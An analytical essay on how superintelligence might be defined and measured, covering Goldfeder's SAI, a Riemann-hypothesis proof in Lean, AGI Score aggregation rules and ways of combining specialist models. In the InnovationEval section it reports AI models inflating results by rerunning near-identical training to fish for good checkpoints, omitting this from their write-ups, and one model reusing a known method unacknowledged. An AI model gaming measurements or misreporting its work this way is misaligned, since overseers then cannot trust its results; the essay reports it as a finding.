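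Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It need not perform any of these tasks at the outset. They measure how quickly a system acquires new skills instead of using a checklist, because the number of possible skills is unlimited and no one could test them all.

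Their case for specialisation rests partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. They also argue that a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat a system that divides the same capacity among many, and that training on unrelated tasks can make performance worse on each. They conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. For important applications such as medicine, they recommend building the strongest specialists available and, where necessary, combining them into systems with carefully engineered coordination.

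System A consists of such specialists, but it is not an SAI because it cannot learn a fifth task. System B comes closer because its language model can learn some things from instructions and examples. A version that trained a new specialist for each unfamiliar task would fit the proposal well if it learned fast enough.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not say how fast a system must learn or how to choose the tasks on which to measure its speed, even though they reject other definitions for being impossible to assess. Suppose that one system learns board games in an hour and languages in a year, and another does the reverse. Ranking them requires weights for games and languages, so the definition again depends on a checklist of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not defined "utility", the property that decides which tasks beyond human reach count, and they leave its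 exact definition to a separate debate. But a system that can learn chip design and not poetry would pass under an economic definition of utility and might fail under another.

The No Free Lunch argument is also weaker than it looks. The theorem covers all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern, while the tasks people care about share much of their structure. Skill at reading, for example, helps with both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with related ones, so the theorem cannot show that a generalist must do worse on the tasks that matter. Gemini, a generalist, achieved a better result at the Mathematical Olympiad than the one AlphaProof had helped to achieve a year earlier. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that models which send each input to different internal experts are specialised internally, and they do count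 such models as support for their thesis. But if internal specialisation counts, almost any successful general model could support it.

They also doubt that language models can work reliably over long stretches, because errors compound. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula no longer applies if a model can find its errors and go back to fix them. In mathematics, a computer can find the errors, and in November 2026 a language model helped to produce a proof of 17 million lines.

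### "Superintelligent at mathematics"

The proof settles the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function equals zero. The answer determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November. He published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.

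The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks that followed within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

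*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own account, in which he credits both himself and Claude. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alpöge expected one of its suggestions, about the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument, to astonish other mathematicians.

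A month earlier OpenAI had released work that involved much less human guidance. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model tried about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of those it tried. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, cited in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. The OpenAI release is better evidence of what a model can do alone, although the Riemann proof is the greater achievement.

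Calling a system "superintelligent at mathematics" is coherent. Bostrom's "engineering superintelligence" has the same form, and this is no stranger than calling AlphaFold superhuman at predicting structures. But the claim must specify who the system is compared with and what the domain includes, and mathematics is a wide domain. Mathematicians choose problems, invent concepts, prove theorems and explain them to each other. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI outdoes any individual mathematician at proving or refuting statements already written down, but weaker evidence about the other activities. Alpöge chose the Riemann problem and the initial approach, and there is not yet a written version that people can readily follow. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

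A system could be superintelligent at mathematics and useless at everything else, so a claim of superintelligence at mathematics does not imply ASI in the unqualified sense. That inference needs the further premise that the ability, or the method that produced it, carries over to other domains. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the method will extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might produce weapons-grade uranium. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which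 case models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Persuasion is a useful test of this disagreement because it is neither abstract nor easy to verify step by step. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So superhuman performance is not confined to mathematics and code. But persuasion has a measurable result, such as a change of opinion or a donation, and in that respect it fits Yudkowsky's category of things one can test.

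Unlike mathematics, social manipulation is also on Bostrom's list. But beating champions is not enough for the superpower he describes, which requires outdoing the combined persuasive ability of everyone else, including governments, churches and advertisers. A conversation in an experiment also leaves out much of what a manipulator would have to do, such as choosing whom to approach and keeping their trust for months.

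### A test of inventing a training method

AI research is the decisive task that matters most to the key-task criterion. Forecasters treat its full automation as a separate milestone. Williams notes that the work behind the Riemann proof resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, so skill at one might mean skill at the other. Epoch AI tested the second skill more directly with InnovationEval, which measures whether a model can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

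The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of processor time. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Epoch compared how much each model's method improved on the baseline with how much SDPO did. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60 (invented figures), a new method that scored 55 would have achieved half of SDPO's gain.

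On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, the part of its improvement that Epoch accepted was 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their records show that they recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. This matters for the self-improvement argument because a research system that distorts its own measurements can't reliably tell whether its successor is better,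 and in this case people had to check everything.

Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. Knowing the idea helped at least one model, but implementing it was still difficult, so the models fall short in carrying out research as well as in having ideas.

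The test is limited evidence against superhuman research ability. It used one technique, which Epoch picked from papers that had succeeded. Most human researchers would probably not invent something as good as SDPO on request either, and Epoch's comparison leaves out those who tried and failed. The test does show that the models fell short of good human work on this task, which a system far better than any laboratory should at least match. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers one reason why other results look more favourable, which is that most evaluations of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

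AI can speed up AI research without being able to do it alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight hours. The self-improvement process could therefore begin while people still supply the judgement that AI lacks, though its speed would depend partly on how fast those people work.

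InnovationEval also shows why the altered System A is harder to build than it sounds. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but AI research involves reading papers, writing software, designing experiments and recognising when a good score is only luck. Strategising and social manipulation are similarly broad. A component good enough at AI research to meet the key-task criterion would need many of a general system's abilities, and its builders could not list all its tasks in advance. It would hardly count as narrow under Morris and colleagues' definition, and the Go player, structure predictor and theorem prover beside it would contribute little to the result.

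## How uneven scores are combined into one verdict

A system that matches people in nine domains out of ten and can do nothing in the tenth scores 90% if an examiner averages its results, and zero if the examiner goes by its weakest domain. Any definition that says "virtually all domains" needs a rule somewhere between these two. Most work on combining scores concerns AGI, but the arithmetic is the same for ASI. The rule matters especially for composite systems, because their builders can choose which gaps to fill.

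### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The paper adapts ten of the broad abilities to AI and gives each a tenth of the total score. The table shows its scores for two OpenAI models, on a scale where 100 is the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

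| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 20 | 40 |
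| Long-term memory storage | Learning from new experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI Score** | Arithmetic mean | **27** | **57** |

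One version of the paper gives GPT-5 a total score of 58. That version's summary lists working memory at 50, but the domain's detailed scores add up to 40.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still uses a profile from their original table. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different taxonomy of cognitive abilities and a way to test systems across it. Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for a newer model, so the 57 illustrates the method but doesn't measure how capable AI is today.

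The score also stops at AGI. A system can't get more than 100 in mathematics, so a superhuman theorem prover can't score higher than a very good student. System A might get some of the mathematics points but none elsewhere, so its total would be 10% or less. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's 2014 wording. Measuring it with the same ten domains would require scores above 100, and a plain average would then give absurd results. A system with 1,000 in one domain and zero in the other nine would average 100.

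With the ceiling in place, a high pass mark limits how low a model's score in any one domain can be. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) includes a forecast by Adam Khoja, who also worked on the original paper. He gives a 50% chance that a company releases a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, Khoja said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he gave no new score. A model above 95% has lost fewer than 50 of the 1,000 points available across the ten domains, so it must have more than 50 of the 100 points in each. This limit weakens as the number of domains grows. If the test had a hundred equally weighted domains, a model could score zero in four of them and still average 96%.

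### Tools that stand in for a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. For example, GPT-5 could not store new experiences, but users could paste whole collections of documents into its context window, the text it can take in at once. This works for an afternoon's task, but it is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that often invents facts can search for the correct ones instead, which hides its inability to recall its own knowledge reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues say search also hides a more serious gap, the lack of a private memory that the model keeps updating.

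Search doesn't always stop a system from inventing content. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools retrieved real documents. A later evaluation found invented content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes nearly the opposite view of tools. Current models normally work with search engines and code interpreters, and Krakauer compares testing them without these tools to judging a literate person's intelligence without letting them write. On this view, System B deserves credit for whatever its specialists and tools let it do.

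Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be a module, such as a small set of extra weights that the system keeps adjusting as it gains experience. They object to added components only when these do just part of the job, which a test can often detect. Their tasks for memory storage include recalling a grocery list, which a simple database could do, and applying a user's corrections consistently over time without a reminder. A database of old conversations fails the second task unless something else in the system works out when an old correction applies. If a composite passes the whole range of tasks over several weeks, it is hard to see why its memory should count for less because it was added as a separate component.

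### From full compensation to none

The AGI Score lets a system make up for a weakness in one domain with a strength in another. Compensability is the degree to which a scoring rule allows this. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an AGI measure should allow less of it, and uses a formula called the generalised mean to control how much:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

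Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores in the n domains, and the exponent p sets the compensability. Lowering p makes weak domains count for more. Four values of p give familiar rules, which a system with scores of 100 and 25 can illustrate:

- Arithmetic mean (p = 1): add the scores and divide by their number, which gives 62.5. A point gained in one domain is worth as much as a point gained in any other.
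- Geometric mean (p = 0, where the formula itself breaks down and its limit takes over): multiply the scores and take the nth root, which gives 50. Doubling the 25 now helps as much as doubling the 100 would. A single zero makes the result zero.
- Harmonic mean (p = −1): divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, which gives 40. Low scores have large reciprocals, so they dominate.
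- Minimum (p approaching −∞): take the lowest score, which is 25. Nothing counts except improving the weakest domain.

Fourati proposes averaging M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1, which equals half the area under the curve of M<sub>p</sub> over that range. GPT-5 gets 24% on this area score, compared with 58% on the arithmetic mean (Fourati used the higher of the two published totals). GPT-4 gets 7% instead of 27%. The system with nine perfect domains and one zero would drop from 90% to about 38%.

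Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the profile contains a zero, which should make the geometric mean zero. The result is higher because Fourati replaces any zero with a floor of one millionth. If scores run from 0 to 1, this floor produces the reported 16, while a floor of one billionth would produce about 8 and a floor of one hundredth about 39. The result depends so heavily on the choice of floor that it is almost useless as a measure of GPT-5. The area score depends less on the floor, and would only fall from 24 to about 22 with a true zero.

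The main argument for limiting how far high scores can offset low ones is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and lasting learning needs long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, comparing a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% while having a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which seems closer to taking the minimum score than the average their article uses.

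But a strict rule can also give the wrong answer. A blind historian would score zero on visual processing, and therefore zero overall under the geometric mean, despite clearly having general intelligence. The argument from dependence is stronger for memory than for sight or hearing, but the formula treats all ten domains alike.

Results under strict rules also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. Each of GPT-5's ten scores is itself an average. Its 70 for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback, and Fourati calculates that a geometric mean with the same weights would cut the 70 to 19. Its 60 for auditory processing would fall almost to zero, because GPT-5 cannot judge rhythm or music. If abilities are divided finely enough, most people would also score zero on at least one.

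Fourati supports the area score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and could be close by chance. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, has scored 85% on the same puzzles, but its area score cannot be much above 38% if it still has no long-term memory storage.

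Fourati also applied the method to 17 public benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an area score of 67%. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking on these benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 narrowly beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the arithmetic mean, 58 to 57, but loses by the harmonic mean, 11 to 17. The reversal comes from two low scores. GPT-5.1 got 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude got 36.2%, and 1.0% on a set of very hard contest problems in mathematics, where Claude got 1.6%. The mathematics scores differ by only 0.6 points, yet this affects the harmonic means more than the difference on the screen test does. Both models can do some mathematics, but the contest problems were too hard for them, and a strict rule treats a very hard test in the same way as a missing ability.

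### Adding a memory module to GPT-5

Suppose that engineers join GPT-5 to a mediocre memory module, which raises its long-term memory storage from 0 to 30 and leaves the other nine scores in the table unchanged. Fourati simulated the same improvement. Starting from the total of 57, it has these effects:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | About 54 |
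| Harmonic mean | 0 | About 49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 |

Raising reasoning from 70 to 100 would have increased the arithmetic mean as much as the merger did, but it would not have changed the score under the other three rules. The merger more than doubles the area score, to about 54. A strict rule therefore gives builders a good reason to merge systems, provided that the new part covers a domain where the old system fails. Joining GPT-5 to AlphaFold or AlphaGo would not change any of these figures, because none of the ten domains includes protein structures or Go.

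Much of the jump in the geometric mean comes from raising the memory storage score above zero. A nearly useless module that raised it from 0 to 1 would lift the geometric mean to about 39, while going from 1 to 30 would add only another 15 points. A developer could therefore improve the geometric mean by adding a token ability in every missing domain. The harmonic mean is harder to exploit this way, since the same module would raise it only to about 9.

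The example also assumes that the new module affects nothing else, but it might help in other domains. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when given the puzzles as text instead of images, so a better vision module could raise the reasoning score too. A module could also do harm, for example by retrieving irrelevant memories, and an average might not reveal it. Reynolds describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven percentage points on average, but the average score changed by less than one point because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

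### Two specialists with a perfect score

In an invented example, one specialist scores 100 in the first five domains of the AGI Score and zero in the rest, and another does the reverse. Each has an arithmetic mean of 50 and a geometric mean of zero. If a switch like the one in System A sends each test question to whichever specialist is better at it, the pair scores 100 in all ten domains, so it gets 100 under every rule from the arithmetic mean to the minimum.

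Strict rules can't prevent this, because they use only the ten domain scores. If every question belongs to a single domain, the pair's score in each domain is simply the better of the two specialists' scores. An integrated system with the same ten scores would get the same total under any formula. The test can detect a bad switch, since sending one question in ten to the wrong specialist would cut the pair's score to 90, but it can't show whether the specialists can work together. A bundle can provide the breadth that a psychometric definition measures, which Aguilera Briones notes is coverage of a fixed set of domains and not transfer to new conditions.

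To tell the two apart, a test needs questions that require several abilities at once. The AGI Score already includes some. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together. A specialist that only hears the dialogue can't tell which character lied about what the audience has just seen, and neither can one that only sees the pictures. Another task requires the system to remember links between sounds and images. Many ordinary questions also mix abilities. Working out what another person believes takes both reasoning and general knowledge, so the specialist that reasons perfectly but has no general knowledge would probably not score 100 in reasoning.

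Some tasks that combine two senses are unsuitable, including the dual n-back, which is also in the battery. In this task, a person watches a series of images while listening to a series of sounds, and reports whenever an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. People find this hard because they have to divide their attention, but two specialised systems could each follow one series without exchanging any information.

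The number of combined questions also matters. Working memory across different senses counts for only 2% of the AGI Score, so a bundle that failed that part completely and got everything else right would still score 98%. Comparing results on combined questions with results on the separate skills they require would be more informative. Suppose a system correctly answers 95% of questions about sounds and 95% of questions about images. If its errors are independent and combining the answers adds no difficulty, it should get about 90% of questions that need both right, or somewhat less if errors accumulate as work passes between the parts. A score of 10% would show that the parts barely exchange information.

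Reynolds's general principle is that good evidence for two separate steps is not good evidence for the chain that joins them. One study might show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most mistakes in draft memos. Together they don't show that lawyers will catch this model's mistakes, because the second study may have covered different drafts. Similarly, excellent results for a structure predictor and for a language model don't establish that System B can compare three enzymes, so System B has to be tested on that task. Success would be some evidence for integration, though it may not be enough to meet a definition that requires a single system.

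### Whether AI scores share a general factor

If all ten abilities rose and fell together, as they partly do in people, it would hardly matter how their scores were combined. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical summary of this pattern the general factor, or *g*. According to Krakauer, *g* usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores.

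Many AI leaderboards implicitly assume the opposite. As *AI Cartography* (2026) describes it, they treat each benchmark as a measure of a separate ability, unrelated to the rest. Studies of language models have mostly found that benchmark scores are closely related:

- David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between benchmarks in that study as 0.73. An earlier study of only 29 models found a lower average, 0.56, and three factors instead of one.
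- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor with 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.
- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the figure at 79% for a set of the most advanced models.
- Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of this arose because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure was 77%.

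These results support ranking language models by a plain average. In Krakauer's data, the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so a model's position on the factor is nearly the same as its average score. Changing the weights would seldom change the order much. But the results are a problem for measuring breadth. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing and that researchers need tests of more distinct, basic abilities.

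A strong general factor also can't rule out a serious gap, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. If every model in a study scored zero, the memory scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with any other score. The study could still find a strong general factor in the remaining scores.

The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer compared seven models from the year to March 2024 with seven from the following six months, and found that its share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to build models for code or long chains of reasoning and to give them tools. This is only a hint, because each group had just seven models. Krakauer also argues that skills now trade off against each other, because the benchmarks mostly correlate negatively once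 the general factor has been removed, with an average of −0.24. But the average would be about −0.25 even if no skills traded off. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, which makes the benchmarks correlate negatively on average.

All these studies cover language models, whose developers train them on similar text and improve many of their abilities at once. AlphaFold would score zero on all of the benchmarks. A composite's abilities need not improve together either, because its builders can add them one at a time. A language model that does well in mathematics is probably also good at answering science questions, since the two have gone together in other language models. An examiner couldn't infer the same about System B from its theorem prover,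 and would have to test B on science questions directly.

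## How specialised systems are joined, and what joining has achieved

System B's theorem prover may help with more than proofs, depending on how its builders connected it to the language model. The four ways of joining AI systems differ in what passes between the parts. In some, training on one subject changes how the system handles another, while in others a part receives only a request or a finished result.

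### Merging weights

Engineers who merge weights usually start with several copies of one trained model. Suppose one team trains its copy further on mathematics and another trains its copy on Japanese. Each copy now differs slightly from the original at every weight. The engineers scale these differences and add them to the original:

w<sub>merged</sub> = w<sub>original</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>(w<sub>maths</sub> − w<sub>original</sub>) + λ<sub>2</sub>(w<sub>Japanese</sub> − w<sub>original</sub>)

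If a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.62 in the mathematics model and 0.46 in the Japanese model, the differences from the original are +0.12 and −0.04. With both scaling factors λ set to 1, the merged weight is 0.58. Doing this for billions of weights produces a single network that is no larger than the original and takes no more computation to run.

The merged network can do things that none of the originals did well. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes*, merged one Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English, and used an automated search to find good proportions. On mathematics problems written in Japanese, the three originals scored 10%, 18% and 30%, and the merged model scored 52%. This is about the clearest evidence that joining specialists can create a new ability, since none of the three had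 been trained on that combination.

However, all three had the same starting model, and the method depends on that. Two networks trained separately may use different units for the same job, so averaging their weights can combine weights that have unrelated functions. Even models with the same starting point can conflict. If mathematics training raises a weight and Japanese training lowers it, the two changes partly cancel, and such conflicts become more common as engineers add models.

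### Training a mixture of experts

At certain layers of a mixture of experts, a gating network scores every expert for the current token. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. If two experts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the next layer receives seven-tenths of one output plus three-tenths of the other. The next token may go to different experts.

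Despite their name, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model rarely each learn a separate subject, such as chemistry or law. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it, even when comparing biology papers with philosophy papers. Every token also passes through layers that all the experts share, so training on one subject can improve how the model handles another.

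A gating network commonly fails by sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. These experts then learn faster and receive even more tokens, while the rest stay almost untrained. Builders usually prevent this by adding a training penalty for uneven use of the experts.

One variant does begin with finished specialists. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained copies of a language model separately on subjects such as mathematics and code. They then turned parts of each copy into experts in a new model, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the new model a little more so that it learned which expert to use. Like merging weights, this method needs copies of a single original model.

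### Routing

A router predicts which of the available models will answer a request well enough and forwards the request to that model. The model's answer comes back unchanged. Some routers also factor in price, and a cascade tries a cheap model before an expensive one.

Routing only selects which part handles a request, so the joined system can't do better than its best part on any single request, though it can beat every part on average. Suppose model X answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and model Y answers 70, including 15 that X gets wrong. A perfect router would get 95 right. Neither model can answer the remaining five, and a real router will lose some of the 95 by choosing the wrong model.

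Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* that a router with specialists should nevertheless beat a single general model by a wide margin. A general model that learns many conflicting tasks must use compromise weights that are ideal for none of them. They also compare how fast errors shrink with more training data. Suppose it takes D numbers to describe an input, but each task depends on at most d of them. Ignoring constants, the error of a single model trained on N examples is about N<sup>−1/D</sup>, and the error of K specialists behind a router is about K × N<sup>−1/d</sup>.

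If D is 20, d is 5 and there are four specialists (all invented values), then with a million examples the single model's error is 0.50 and the specialists' combined error is 0.25. With ten billion examples, the errors fall to 0.32 and 0.04. Below about 10,000 examples, the single model has the lower error because the formula adds up the errors of all four specialists.

The formula assumes that the router makes almost no mistakes, that the tasks separate cleanly, and that the single model has to learn the whole 20-dimensional space without exploiting any structure in it. The last assumption, like the No Free Lunch argument, leaves out how much real tasks have in common. The result therefore shows that specialists outperform the single model under conditions that favour them, but not how often real tasks meet those conditions.

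Companies also use routers to limit misuse. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes separate AI systems that check requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry for possible misuse. When one of them flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5 and handles the rest of the conversation. Anthropic admits that this sometimes catches harmless requests, so a chemist with an innocent question might get a weaker answer than Fable 5 would have given alone.

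### Orchestration

An orchestrator typically works in five steps:

1. It reads the request and divides it into pieces.
2. It chooses a part for each piece and writes an input in the form that part accepts.
3. The part returns a result.
4. The orchestrator examines the result and may try again or change the plan.
5. It combines the results into an answer.

A poster from the Swiss university EPFL describes a theorem-proving system with a design much like System B. A large language model breaks a theorem into smaller statements and passes each to a smaller model that EPFL trained to write proofs in Lean. Successful proofs go into a shared record, and the large model revises its plan when a proof fails.

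Here the parts exchange results, which routing doesn't allow, so the whole system can complete tasks that no part could complete alone. But the exchange doesn't make any part more skilled. For example, System B's language model can use a protein structure that it couldn't have predicted, but it is no better at predicting structures afterwards. The system keeps nothing from the exchange unless its builders store the result or train the model on it.

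ToolOrchestra describes a small model trained to call search engines, code interpreters, specialised models and larger general models, including GPT-5. This orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and it cost less to run. The gain over the system's strongest component was only two points, and GPT-5 presumably supplied much of the ability.

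Orchestration can fail at any of the five steps. The orchestrator may divide the problem badly, send the wrong input to a specialised system, or accept a wrong result.

### Patchwork AGI

The four methods all assume that somebody sets out to join the parts. The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers whether general intelligence could also appear without any one builder. Under its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, many agents that each fall short of AGI become generally intelligent as a group, because each has skills that others lack. Eric Drexler had already argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent.

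Their example is a report on a company's finances that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. Agent A takes the request and assigns the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures, and Agent A then summarises the results.

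A current general agent with a search engine and a code interpreter could probably do all four jobs, so the example is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for showing that it is needed. Tomašev and colleagues expect the division of labour to last because the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses therefore choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists. They also point out that a group can get around the limits of a single model, such as how much text it can take in at once.

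Agents from different companies can work together only if they share a way of communicating. The Model Context Protocol is a shared format for connecting models to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange tasks with one another. Linking each of 50 agents to every other agent would take 1,225 custom connections, whereas with a common protocol each agent needs only one. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. But agents that share a protocol can still interpret a valid message differently. For example, one agent could send revenue in thousands of dollars to another that expects millions.

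Transaction costs are the costs of delegating a job beyond the price of the work itself, such as finding a suitable agent, connecting to it and checking its results. If a specialist charges $2 for a job that would cost a general agent $5 to do itself, delegating saves money only if the transaction costs less than $3. High transaction costs would therefore keep the network sparse and delay patchwork AGI. If they fell almost to zero, the network could grow quickly, perhaps faster than anyone could put safeguards in place. Tomašev and colleagues also expect a slow start, because electricity and computers lowered measured productivity at first, while firms reorganised around them.

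Patchwork AGI might build up gradually as agents acquire skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. They would still count a network that relies on people for some narrow jobs, as long as it sets its own goals, but they call this a weaker sense of AGI.

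The patchwork hypothesis is about AGI, and reaching superintelligence this way would be harder. Adding agents widens a network's range, but a network of mediocre specialists would not necessarily outperform the best people in any field. Genewein and colleagues name four routes to ASI: scaling up AGI, new kinds of AI, self-improvement and large groups of agents. Unlike the patchwork, the last route starts with agents that are already AGI.

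### Coordination as the missing ingredient

In the patchwork hypothesis, agents need each other because each lacks certain skills. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, thinks that missing skills are not the main problem. In Chang's view, a large language model already holds a vast store of patterns, much like the fast, automatic part of human thinking. What it lacks is the slow, deliberate part, which Chang wants to build as a separate layer with four levels of control:

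- Anchoring connects the task to the right patterns.
- Verification checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.
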